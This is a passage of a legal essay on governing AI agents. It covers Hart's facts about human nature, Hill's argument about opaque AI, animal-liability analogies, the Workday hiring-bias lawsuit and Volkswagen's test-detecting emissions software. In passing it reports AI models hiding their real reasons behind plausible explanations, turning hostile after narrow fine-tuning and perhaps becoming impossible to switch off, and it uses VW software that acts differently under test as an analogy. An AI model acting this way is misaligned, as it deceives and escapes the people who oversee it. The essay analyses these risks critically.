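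Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, uses the word "domesticated" differently. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), he sorts AI agents by how dangerous they are and whether someone controls and answers for them. He calls an airline's chatbot that offers an unauthorized discount a Pomeranian, and a military system a pitbull, because it is dangerous but has a clear owner. This helps a victim identify whom to sue, but it does not help a court decide whether the owner should pay without proof of fault. A zoo's tiger also has a clear owner, and the law still classes it as wild.

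### Hart's five facts

Judges know humans better than any other species, and some of that knowledge is so basic to law that it rarely comes up. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart tried to list this basic knowledge in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He gave up most of the doctrine of natural law, which holds that reason can discover principles human law must follow, but kept what he called its minimum content. If people generally want to survive, and if five plain facts about them and their world hold, then any workable legal system must contain certain rules. Hart stressed that these facts could have been otherwise, so one can ask whether they hold for an AI agent.

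**Vulnerability.** Every society restricts violence because people can hurt and kill each other. Hart remarked that some animals have shells that make them nearly immune to attack by their own kind, and a species like that would have less use for such restrictions. An AI agent has no body to attack, and if someone deletes a running instance, anyone who has a copy of the weights can start another. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) consider what a just society would owe future AI systems that qualified as persons, and expect such systems to be vulnerable in different ways from people. That seems right, but people and AI agents would not be vulnerable to each other in the way Hart had in mind. An agent can empty someone's bank account, and the victim can't take anything comparable from the agent.

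Nobody is strong enough to dominate everyone else alone for long, because "even the strongest must sleep". Hart thought this approximate equality did more than any other fact to make compromise necessary. It also makes sanctions possible, since the people who support the law can usually overpower those who break it. He thought organized sanctions between states had been impossible for centuries because states differ enormously in strength.

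Today's AI agents have some advantages over people, since they don't sleep and can run as thousands of copies, but they generally depend on hardware that a company can switch off. For now, the relationship between people and agents is closer to that of a keeper and an animal than to that of two citizens. *Superintelligence and Law* warns that disabling agents may become impossible in practice once they are more capable than humans.

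Law, in Hart's account, assumes that people have **limited altruism**. They are neither angels, who would not need rules against harming others, nor devils, who could not be governed by any. Hart's devils are ungovernable partly because they destroy without caring what happens to them as a result. A model could be just as indifferent without any malice. If it was trained to finish a task and had no stake in its own future, the threat of shutdown might not restrain it, even if it was otherwise kinder than most people.

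**Limited resources.** Food, clothing and shelter are scarce, so people need rules about property. They also divide up their work, so they need a way to make binding promises. An AI agent runs on chips and electricity, which are scarce too, but its operator usually pays for them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that this kind of need would make AI systems depend on people as people depend on each other. An agent may well seek money or computing power to finish a task, so it can break property rules, but it has less to gain than a person does when others follow them.

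**Limited understanding and strength of will.** Most people can see that the rules benefit them, but everyone is sometimes tempted to cheat. Hart thought punishment reassures people who would obey anyway that cheats will not take advantage of them. He did not think fear of it was the normal reason for obedience. Models have a version of this weakness. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar find strong evidence that language models can analyze moral questions, but call them "deeply inconstant" in acting on the answers. A fine can outweigh what a person usually stands to gain by giving in to temptation, but a model that behaves differently because someone reworded the request may have no such gain.

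Hart's facts about human nature fit AI agents badly on the whole, but this matters less than it may seem as long as a human keeper is in control. Like an AI agent, a tiger can't keep a promise, but courts don't need its cooperation because its keeper can keep promises and has a body, a bank account and a reputation to protect. The poor fit becomes serious when nobody controls the agent, or when lawyers propose to govern it directly.

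*Superintelligence and Law* finds one possible way to do the latter in Hart's own work. Hart distinguished people who obey a rule to avoid punishment from people who take an "internal point of view" and accept the rule as a standard for their own conduct. If developers could train agents to accept the law in this way, the agents would comply even when they could not be punished. This would be better than deterrence if it worked. But developers would have to check that the training had worked by identifying the model's dispositions, and the continuity reply was supposed to make that unnecessary.

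### Hill's argument from shared human nature

The philosopher Scott Hill makes the most direct case that knowledge of the species is what matters. His *Against the double standard argument in AI ethics* (2024) answers the argument of Zerilli and colleagues that it is unfair to demand more transparency from AI than from people. Hill grants, for the sake of argument, that AI is at least as transparent as people, but he denies that this settles the question, because two agents can be equally opaque while what is hidden in one is far more dangerous than what is hidden in the other.

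Hill's first example is the thought experiment of an AI that turns the universe into paper clips because that is a strange but effective way to follow its instructions. People's hidden mental processes may be just as hard to inspect, but nothing in them would lead anyone to do that. Hill thinks an AI's ability to give plausible reasons after the fact makes the problem worse, since those reasons could hide what would alarm people. He allows that the danger may not be real, but argues that one can't dismiss it by observing that people are opaque too.

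The second example is discrimination. Zerilli and colleagues had replied to worries about biased software by noting that people are biased too. Hill accepts this reply for familiar kinds of bias, but he argues that while people will go on being racist in predictable ways, AI may invent new ways of being racist and of hiding it. He gives no example of a new form, so his argument is more a reason to look for one than evidence that one exists.

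Hill then judges any class of decision-makers by how far its hidden processes are "stable, uniform, and safe". Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments and are much alike, whereas AI systems change quickly and their developers train them on different data for different goals. He applies this test to imaginary cases to show that he is not simply favoring humans. If there were only one kind of AI, it changed as slowly as people do, and long observation had shown it to be predictable, it might deserve the same treatment as a person. If new kinds of humans appeared as fast as new AI systems do, and might be as indifferent to others' concerns, nobody should entrust decisions to them.

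This is close to the reasoning behind the animal rule, and it explains why opaque people are tolerable as jurors, doctors and neighbors. But "safe" overstates humanity's record, which includes many massacres. University of Oxford's *Ethics washing and us washing* (2026) warns against "us-washing", or whitewashing ourselves in comparisons with AI. People have long known how they are dangerous, and they have designed locks, audits and murder statutes accordingly. Hill's argument still holds if "familiar" replaces "safe", and it is probably stronger, because it no longer depends on AI being worse than people.

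"Uniform" needs qualifying too. Different companies' models may differ more than people do, as Hill says, but instances of one model are more alike than any two people.

### Psychopaths, companies and models raised on human text

One reply is that law already governs people who lack much of ordinary human nature. Nerantzi (2025) compares AI agents in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?* with the kind of psychopath who is calm and strategic rather than impulsive. Both lack guilt, remorse and compassion, but both can reason well about how to get what they want. Courts generally hold psychopaths responsible for their crimes, so law can evidently govern people who do not share others' moral feelings.

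The reply works against the view that law depends on conscience. It is less effective against Hill, because a psychopath is otherwise an ordinary human being who sleeps, can be outnumbered, and wants to avoid prison. Nerantzi describes psychopaths as self-interested, while an AI agent pursues goals that someone assigned to it. Krook is wrong that psychopaths are impossible to punish because they feel no guilt, since prison confines people whether or not they feel remorse. Krook is more persuasive in arguing that prison has no good equivalent for AI. If a court shuts down one instance, the user can open a new chat, and if it shuts down the whole model, it also stops all the instances that did nothing wrong.

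Fanatics are a harder case for Hill. Like Hart's devils, a suicide bomber does not care what the attack will do to him, so no penalty will deter him. States cope by controlling explosives, watching for preparations and arresting people early. These methods would work on an agent with any values or none, and a government could similarly restrict what AI agents can reach. But they are expensive and intrusive, and would be a poor way to govern a workforce. States can sustain them against fanatics because fanatics are rare and most other people help to stop them.

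Companies seem to offer a better counterexample. A company has no body, never sleeps, can outlive everyone who founded it and may be far stronger than any individual. It therefore fails several of Hart's conditions, yet courts still govern it. Krook describes an Australian doctrine, systems intentionality, under which a court can find a company's state of mind in its policies and practices, including automated ones, without identifying a guilty employee. Under that doctrine, a company that releases a barely tested AI agent could count as reckless.

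This helps a court that wants to hold an AI developer liable. But it does not show that law can work without assumptions about human nature, because people still make the company's decisions, and they can refuse orders, report wrongdoing to the police or be imprisoned. The Australian doctrine also requires that senior people authorized the system. A company that handed most of its work to AI agents would gradually lose the employees who make it governable, and courts could rely less on their experience with ordinary companies.

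One reply is that AI is less alien than Hill assumes, because language models may pick up human judgment along with human grammar from their training text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model first learns to simulate many characters from this text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. It recommends reasoning about the assistant's psychology much as one would about a person's. If this is right, some of what jurors know about people also applies to models.

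The training text contains every sort of character, so a model that has learned to imitate a conscientious clerk has also learned to imitate a swindler, and it isn't always clear what makes it switch. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes shaping a model's character as "more of an art than a science" and recalls that xAI's chatbot Grok briefly called itself "MechaHitler". The Common Reader's *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* recounts an experiment in which training on a very narrow dataset made a model's behavior broadly hostile. People also change for the worse, but seldom this abruptly or for so slight a reason. So models may well be human-like and still unstable, and Hill's argument depends only on the instability.

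A model can also sound human without deciding as humans do. If it adds by its own method but describes carrying the one, it will seem entirely human to anyone who reads only the description. What models inherit from human text is probably most reliable in everyday situations, which people have written about often. It gives less assurance in situations nobody has described, and those worry Hill most.

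### Which animal a new model resembles

A newly released model doesn't fit either of the common law's categories well. It is hard to call it wild under the Restatement, because an ordinary chatbot, unlike a tiger, is not likely to injure someone unless restrained. But the rule for domestic animals depends on whether the animal has a tendency that is abnormal for its kind, and nobody yet knows what is normal for a new model. Earlier models and the developer's tests provide some evidence. The closest comparison may be a pup from a new dog-wolf cross that behaved well in its breeder's kennel.

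If a court treats the pup as a dog and everyone was careful, the first person it bites bears the loss, but if the court treats it as a wolf, the keeper does. The choice decides who pays while people are still learning what the animal is like. For AI, there is a good case for making the developer pay, because it chose the training, ran the tests and can withdraw the model. An ordinary user is more like a family that bought the pup on the breeder's word, and it would be harsh to hold the user strictly liable for a trait the developer missed.

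The case for strict liability also depends on what the agent can do. Weinstock notes that access to money makes an agent much more dangerous, and Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that negligence, product liability and strict liability should each govern different uses of AI. Developers would no doubt borrow the argument about breeding males and say that useful technology deserves the more lenient rule. That argument is reasonable for a homework tutor but weaker for an agent with free access to a company's accounts.

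Even the tiger rule would leave some harms uncovered. The Restatement's version covers only physical harm, so a legislature would have to extend it to reach an AI agent that spreads a false rumor or loses someone's savings. If courts kept the requirement that the injury come from a danger characteristic of that kind of agent, unprecedented harms would be as hard to cover under this rule as they are under negligence.

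## Hidden bias in hiring: Wal-Mart's managers and Workday's software

Most job rejections are lawful, and when one is illegal, it is often only because of the reason behind it. Even the manager who made the decision may not know that reason. Two large American lawsuits deal with this problem. One concerned the judgment of thousands of Wal-Mart managers, and the other concerns Workday software that many large employers use to handle job applications.

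### Disparate impact

A worker who sues for discrimination can try to prove disparate treatment, which means that the employer acted because of race, sex, age or another protected trait. This claim depends on motive. The worker can instead try to prove disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended it. The Supreme Court accepted such claims in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. A North Carolina power company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements kept out far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company could not show that they had much to do with the work. The Court held them illegal without finding that anyone had meant to discriminate.

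Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal statute on discrimination at work, a disparate impact case runs roughly like this:

1. The worker identifies a specific practice, such as a test.

2. The worker shows, usually with statistics, that the practice causes significantly worse results for a protected group.

3. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.

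4. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have served it as well and harmed the group less.

None of these steps requires evidence of anyone's state of mind. An employer with an unjustified test loses whether the person who chose it was prejudiced or just lazy, so disparate impact is one of the best examples for the continuity reply. But Title VII allows punitive damages and damages for distress only for intentional discrimination, so a worker who proves disparate impact can generally recover lost pay and get the practice changed, but not much more. The worker also has to find a practice to challenge, which was the difficulty at Wal-Mart.

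### A million and a half women without a common reason

In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2011, a group of women sought to bring a class action, a single lawsuit that decides many people's claims, on behalf of about 1.5 million current and former employees. They argued that local managers used their discretion over pay and promotion to favor men. Candidates for management training needed an above-average rating, a year in their job and a willingness to relocate, but managers could otherwise choose whom they liked. Women held about 70% of the hourly jobs in the stores but only 33% of the management jobs.

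By five votes to four, the Court ruled that the women could not sue as a class. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that their claims had to share a question whose answer would settle something central to all of them "in one stroke", such as whether a single supervisor had been biased. But the women were challenging millions of decisions with no "glue" to hold the reasons for them together, so a trial could not produce one answer to the question "why was I disfavored". Scalia thought it unbelievable that so many managers would use their discretion in the same way without common direction. A sociologist had testified for the women that Wal-Mart's culture made it vulnerable to bias, but he could not say whether stereotypes had determined 0.5% of the decisions or 95%.

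Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied that leaving so much to managers' discretion could itself be the discriminatory practice, because managers "may be prey to biases of which they are unaware". She gave the example of orchestras, which hired more women once musicians auditioned behind a screen.

Ginsburg was probably right about the managers, but Scalia could still be right about proof. Different managers' hidden biases can add up to a large disparity that no single fact explains. The ruling has the awkward effect of making a company safer from a class action if it leaves promotions to the unexamined judgment of thousands of people than if it gives everyone the same flawed test. The women could still sue individually or in smaller groups, but a woman suing alone would usually have to prove her own manager's motive, and he might have made only a few promotions.

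### What psychologists and economists can measure

The best-known attempt to measure hidden bias in individuals is the implicit association test, which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. In the version about race, people use two keys to sort faces as Black or white and words as pleasant or unpleasant. In one round, white faces share a key with pleasant words, and in another, Black faces do. Most white Americans are faster with the first pairing, and the difference in speed is meant to indicate an association they may not know they have.

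Psychologists disagree over whether this difference predicts how people behave. When Greenwald and colleagues pooled the available studies in 2009, scores on the race test had an average correlation of about 0.24 with behavior, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Oswald and colleagues' 2013 reanalysis put the correlation at about 0.15, which would mean that the scores account for about 2% of the variation in behavior. Greenwald and two colleagues replied that even small effects matter when they recur over millions of decisions. That is a fair point about a society or a very large employer, but it doesn't help a court decide about one manager. Greenwald and his colleagues themselves advised against using the test to identify individuals likely to discriminate.

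Economists test for hiring discrimination without examining what employers think. They run correspondence studies, in which they send employers fictitious applications that differ in a trait such as the applicant's name. In the largest American study, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 80,000 applications for entry-level jobs to 108 of the country's biggest companies. Employers contacted roughly a quarter of the applicants, and were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact an applicant with a distinctively Black name than one with a distinctively white name.

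Companies varied widely around this average. The fifth that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. After allowing for companies that would look biased by chance, Kline and colleagues identified 23 that appeared to discriminate against Black applicants. Companies that recruited centrally tended to discriminate less. This is a correlation, but it fits Ginsburg's worry about discretion.

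This is much better evidence than anyone had about Wal-Mart, because the researchers assigned the names at random, so they knew that the names caused the gap. But they needed hundreds of applications to each company to reach a conclusion about it, and they could not tell which recruiter was biased or which rejections were due to the name. They also studied only the first contact, so they could not detect bias in interviews or promotions.

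### Workday's "unified policy"

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its software and was rejected each time, sometimes within hours. His lawyers argue that the software could have inferred his race and age without a field for either. According to Fisher Phillips' *AI Workplace Screener Faces Bias Lawsuit*, he pointed out that he had attended a historically Black college, that his graduation year indicated his age, and that personality tests could reveal his mental disabilities.

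A hundred rejections in a row is weak evidence of discrimination by itself. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, gives figures that the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness. In 2024, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same chance, about one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would be rejected every time. But chances differ, and people with poor prospects send more applications, so with this many applicants, many such streaks would occur without any discrimination. One biased program used by many employers would also produce them.

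Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate but let Mobley pursue a disparate impact claim. In May 2025, her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* in the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join him in a collective action, which, unlike a class action, requires people to opt in. Mobley had alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Whether that system disadvantages older people is the same question for all of them, so their claims "rise and fall together".

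Lin reached this result without departing from the Wal-Mart ruling. She quoted a passage in it saying that if an employer had used a biased test, everyone the test might have harmed could sue together. She also said that if an employer chose the criteria itself and Workday's software merely applied them, the software would be no different from a spreadsheet, and Workday would not be liable as the employer's agent.

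The order does not find that the software is biased. At this stage Mobley needed little more than plausible allegations, and the only immediate consequence was that other applicants would receive notice of the case. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period, so hundreds of millions of people might be invited to sue. Lin answered that an accusation of widespread discrimination is no reason to withhold notice. More than 15,000 people have since joined the case.

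### Changing one thing and running the program again

A shared program makes it easier to bring a case and may also make it easier to find out what happened. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argued that human decisions are often too ambiguous for courts to know whether anyone discriminated, and that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect if the law required companies to keep the right records. Those records could be used for counterfactual testing, in which a tester changes one trait in an application, runs the program again and compares the results.

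In a hypothetical test, a program screens 2,000 people for accounting jobs, half of them under 40 and half over. The tester counts how many it recommends, then removes possible clues to age from the older applicants' files and runs those files again.

| Applications | Recommended | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 applicants under 40, as submitted | 300 | 30% |
| 1,000 applicants over 40, as submitted | 180 | 18% |
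| The same older applicants, without graduation year | 210 | 21% |
| The same older applicants, without graduation year or jobs before 2010 | 270 | 27% |

The older applicants' recommendation rate starts at 60% of the younger applicants' rate. Federal guidelines have long treated anything under 80% as a warning sign, so the gap needs an explanation. Removing the graduation year recovers 30 of the 120 missing recommendations, and then removing old jobs recovers another 60. The last 30 might reflect real differences in skill, or a clue to age that the tester missed, such as an old-fashioned e-mail address. Removing the old jobs first could change how many recommendations each step recovers. A careful tester would also shorten the younger applicants' files, in case the program favors short résumés regardless of age.

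The test also works for individuals. If the program rejects a 55-year-old's application but recommends it once the tester removes her graduation year, the year caused the rejection. If the program's output varies between runs, the tester can run each version many times and compare the averages.

Nobody can run this test on a manager. He remembers the first résumé when he reads the second, his mood may have changed, and he will behave more carefully if he knows that lawyers are watching. If they ask for his reason instead, he may sincerely give the wrong one. A correspondence study is the nearest substitute, but it needs hundreds of applications, and researchers could not collect enough data on a manager who fills three jobs a year before he retired.

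Counterfactual tests have limits too, and proxies cause most of them. If a tester changes a graduation year from 1989 to 2014 but leaves in a job from 1992, the résumé may no longer describe a realistic person, and the program's reaction is hard to interpret. There may also be no obvious trait to change. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a claim that Workday's software screens out disabled people through signs such as gaps in their employment history. A program could do that without any information about disability, so deleting the word "disabled" from every file would not change its results. Comparing results for disabled and other applicants would still reveal the disparity. This is why disparate impact statistics remain useful even when someone can test the program directly.

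Kleinberg and colleagues also recommended examining how people built the program, especially what they trained it to predict. A program trained to predict whom managers will hire will copy their habits, but one trained to predict who will do the job well need not. ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory* recounts that Amazon built a recruiting model from a decade of its own hiring data and retired it after it turned out to mark down applicants whose résumés mentioned women's colleges. The case shows how a pattern spread over thousands of old decisions can become visible once a program has learned it, though it doesn't prove that Amazon's managers were biased, since men may have sent most of the applications. Mobley's side alleges that Workday similarly trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, which Workday denies.

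### Workday's answer

Workday has tried to make its software look less like a test and more like Wal-Mart's managers. In two filings on November 10, 2026, it opposed the proposed class action covering race, sex, age and disability, and asked the court to break up the existing collective of older applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes both filings.

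In its opposition, Workday argues that the three features the plaintiffs challenge are not a single system. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two different companies built them using different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. More than 11,500 organizations use its software. Workday says that their own recruiters decide whom to reject, and calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions [the plaintiffs] challenge".

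The three features seem to be a reason to divide the case into three rather than to abandon it. The argument about customers' settings is better, because a feature that harms older applicants at one company may be harmless at another. Lin has already held that such variation did not prevent the older applicants from proceeding together at the preliminary stage, but she left Workday free to prove later that its AI does not operate in a unified way. In principle, a tester could also measure the variation by running the same applications through each customer's settings, whereas no one could have put the same employee before every manager at Wal-Mart.

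Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who joined. If it did not, those people do not belong in the case, however biased the software may be. It seems records could settle this. Workday told Lin in 2025 that it can see which customers have enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, the score that Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant.

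Another argument is that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. This similarity is limited evidence, because most applications end in rejection or silence everywhere. Testing whether the gap between older and younger applicants is wider at the 112 employers than at the others would be quite a good natural experiment, but it requires knowing the applicants' ages.

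The plaintiffs apparently do not know how applicants of different ages fared. According to Workday, the data they obtained from it contains no ages, so their expert did not analyze age and declined to give an opinion on causation. This may be Workday's strongest point at the moment, since a disparate impact case without a measured impact will fail. It is also a little uncomfortable for the company, which told Reuters that its technology "looks only at job qualifications", not at age or other protected traits, and that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. Leaving out an applicant's age does not stop a program from reacting to a graduation year, and it makes the reaction harder to detect. It would be useful to know what data Workday uses to test for age bias. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could serve as a rough guide to age when finding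 people to notify. Statisticians could try the same, though some applicants left such clues out.

Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. The age claims could also fail for a reason unrelated to opacity, because American courts disagree about whether the federal age discrimination statute lets job applicants, and not only employees, sue over disparate impact. Lin ruled that it does, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately.

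### Who would run the tests

The federal government is now less likely to investigate such programs. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported Mobley earlier in the case but later deleted its guidance on AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). A president cannot repeal a statute by executive order, so private plaintiffs can still sue, but starting a case is hard for them. Applicants often do not know that an employer used AI, and they can get the employer's records only after filing a plausible case. The commission can demand records during an investigation, before anyone has sued.

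Some states have moved the other way. In Connecticut, an employer's use of automated decision technology has not been a defense to a discrimination claim since October 1, 2026, as Mills (2026) explains in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. The state's human rights commission may consider an employer's anti-bias testing, but testing does not guarantee protection. Like California's section 1714.46, the rule removes a defense but gives applicants no evidence, so they still have to show that the program discriminated.

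New York City goes further and has required yearly independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. In December 2025, the state comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective because officials had misrouted complaints and only superficially reviewed employers' posted audits. Connecticut's fuller disclosure rules, which cover a tool's name, purpose, the kinds of data it uses and how it assesses people, do not take effect until October 2027.

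## Volkswagen's emissions fraud: how law got inside a corporation

Testing a program shows how it will behave in ordinary use only if it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen (VW) sold about 585,000 diesel cars in the United States with software designed to behave differently during emissions tests than on the road. The case is a useful test of the continuity reply because people in a large company hid the fraud for years, and prosecutors still established who had known about it.

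### Cars that recognized the test

American regulators measure a new car's emissions in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with VW, the company's engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market in 2006 when their supervisors realized that it could not meet strict new limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful pollutants, and still attract enough buyers. The engineers borrowed an idea from VW's subsidiary Audi and wrote software that recognized the test's pattern of speeds. The software let the emissions controls work properly during a test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 35 times as much of these pollutants as the law allowed.

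Exhaust parts in the cars began to fail around 2012. The engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system, so they changed the software to start in road mode and switch to test mode only when it detected a test. They also made it check whether the steering wheel was turning, since the wheel stays still when a car is tested on rollers. VW installed the new version in customers' cars during maintenance and told the customers it was an improvement.

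In March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published on-road emissions measurements of three cars. Two were affected VWs, which emitted up to about 40 times the limit. California's air regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked for an explanation, and for more than a year VW's employees blamed driving patterns and technical faults. The regulators then threatened not to approve the 2016 models. On August 18, 2015, supervisors approved a script for keeping the secret at the next day's meeting in California. At that meeting, an employee disobeyed instructions and revealed that the cars treated emissions differently during tests. VW formally admitted the cheating on September 3, but until November it continued to deny that its larger engines had illegal software.

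In January 2017, VW agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and using false statements to import cars. It also agreed to pay $4.3 billion, made up of a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Settlements over the cars and their pollution had already come to $15.7 billion in 2016, so the U.S. total was about $20 billion.

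Judges also sentenced individuals. A court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former managers of fraud in May 2025 after a trial of almost four years. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) puts the damage to drivers in that case at €2.1 billion. The table shows the four managers' sentences, as listed on the German finance page *Volkswagen Vz Aktie*, and the two American ones.

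| Defendant | Role at VW | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| James Liang | Engineer who calibrated the software | 40 months (US, 2017) |
| Oliver Schmidt | Manager who dealt with US regulators | 7 years (US, 2017) |
| Jens Hadler | Head of diesel engine development | 4 years 6 months (Germany, 2025) |
| Hanno Jelden | Head of drive electronics | 2 years 7 months (Germany, 2025) |
| Former head of development | Board member of the VW brand | 1 year 3 months, suspended (Germany, 2025) |
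| Former department head | Manager | 1 year 10 months, suspended (Germany, 2025) |

The German verdicts could still be appealed when the court announced them. A trial of six more former executives and employees reached the same court in November 2026, according to *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026).

### How prosecutors found out what people knew

Regulators could refuse to approve a car whatever its makers had intended, because American law defines an illegal "defeat device" mainly by its effect, which is to make emissions controls less effective in normal driving without one of a few permitted reasons. But the road measurements did not show whether the high emissions came from fraud or bad engineering, and VW's employees exploited that uncertainty for over a year. The criminal charges also required proof of knowledge and, for fraud, of an intent to deceive.

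Some of that proof was in writing. In May 2006, a VW engineer e-mailed colleagues that Audi's function was "pure" test-beating and could "absolutely not be used" in its current form for the American project. Other engineers objected that autumn, but a supervisor told them to continue and, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012, after engineers explained the software to two more supervisors, the supervisors told them to destroy the document illustrating it. People rarely give such an order about an innocent feature, so the order was itself evidence that the supervisors knew the software was improper.

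The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2015. A company lawyer warned engineers that an order to preserve documents was coming and suggested they "check" their files. Several took this as advice to delete. About 40 employees of VW and Audi deleted thousands of documents, many of which VW later recovered. The company reported the deletions itself and had its lawyers interview hundreds of witnesses, which helped reduce its fine by about 20%.

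Liang had even more reason to help, because he faced prison. He pleaded guilty in September 2016 and agreed to cooperate, four months before VW reached its own agreement. Prosecutors called his "insider's perspective" key to understanding the deception, according to Bloomberg Law's *VW Engineer Sentenced to 40 Months for Emissions Role* (2017). They asked for three years in prison and a $20,000 fine. The BBC's *VW engineer jailed for emissions scandal* reports that the judge imposed 40 months and $200,000 to send a message to others.

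Schmidt's sentence was more than twice as long, though he had learned of the software only in the summer of 2015. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison* says that he then met regulators twice on management's instructions and hid what he knew. The difference between the sentences suggests how much cooperation can shorten a prison term, but the comparison is imperfect because the two men had done different things.

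People inside VW also blamed each other. Its former American chief executive blamed a couple of software engineers, according to BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal*. *VW Exec Sentenced in Emissions Scandal* (Wagman, 2017) reports that Schmidt said his bosses had coached him to lie. The managers convicted in Germany see themselves as scapegoats, according to Automobilwoche. These accounts are self-serving, but investigators can compare them with one another and with the e-mails. They are also mostly about what someone knew and said, which people can report more reliably than the causes of their own choices.

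All these methods depend on people who remember things, disagree with each other and want to stay out of prison. When Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates announced the charges in 2017, she said the conspiracy "involved flesh-and-blood individuals" rather than a faceless corporation. But the threat of prison has geographical limits. Police arrested Schmidt while he was visiting Miami, but prosecutors believed the five men indicted with him were in Germany, which generally does not extradite its citizens to the United States. German courts are still trying to settle who was responsible (Brahmann 2026, *VW-Dieselskandal*).

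### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

Proving what Liang or Schmidt knew does not by itself prove that VW knew anything. Courts need a rule for attributing an employee's state of mind to the company, and they have tried several.

The American federal rule on corporate crime is broad. In 1909, the Supreme Court accepted in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* that a corporation could commit a crime. A railroad manager had given sugar shippers illegal rebates, and the Court held the company responsible because he was doing his job and acting for its benefit. *Operational Agency* explains that this brought vicarious liability into criminal law. VW's plea closely follows the rule, since the company admitted that its employees had acted within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit.

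English courts traditionally required more. Under the identification doctrine, a company had a guilty mind only if its "directing mind and will" had one, which usually meant a director or someone with a director's powers. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price but had only full-price packets on the shelf, because the shop's manager had failed to check. The House of Lords cleared the company because the manager was too junior to be identified with the company and Tesco had a proper system for supervising its shops.

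This rule favors large companies, whose directors are further from the work. The supervisors in VW's plea agreement all ranked below the main management board, although one of them managed about 10,000 people. An English prosecutor relying on what those supervisors knew might well have failed to convict the company under this rule. Parliament widened the rule for economic crimes in 2023, so a senior manager's guilt can now make the company guilty. Since September 2025, a large organization can also be guilty of failing to prevent a fraud meant to benefit it, even if no senior manager knew, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent such frauds.

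Sometimes no single employee knows enough to establish the company's knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller checks at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals. The trial judge told jurors that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, a rule called the collective knowledge doctrine, and the appeals court approved the instruction. Courts have been much more reluctant to establish a company's intent by combining what different employees knew. If one employee makes a false statement in good faith while another knows the truth, it would be odd to conclude that the company lied.

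The doctrine could be useful against an AI developer if one team saw a model fail a test and another saw similar failures when customers used it. But it can only combine what people knew, so it wouldn't help if nobody at the company had noticed a model's dangerous tendency. The British offense avoids this problem by applying an external standard to the company's procedures.

### "No soul to damn"

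A court that convicts a corporation still has to find a way to punish it. An eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor is said to have remarked that a corporation has "no soul to damn, no body to kick", a line the American law professor John C. Coffee Jr. used for the title of a 1981 article. A court can fine a corporation, but Coffee saw several reasons why fines might not work.

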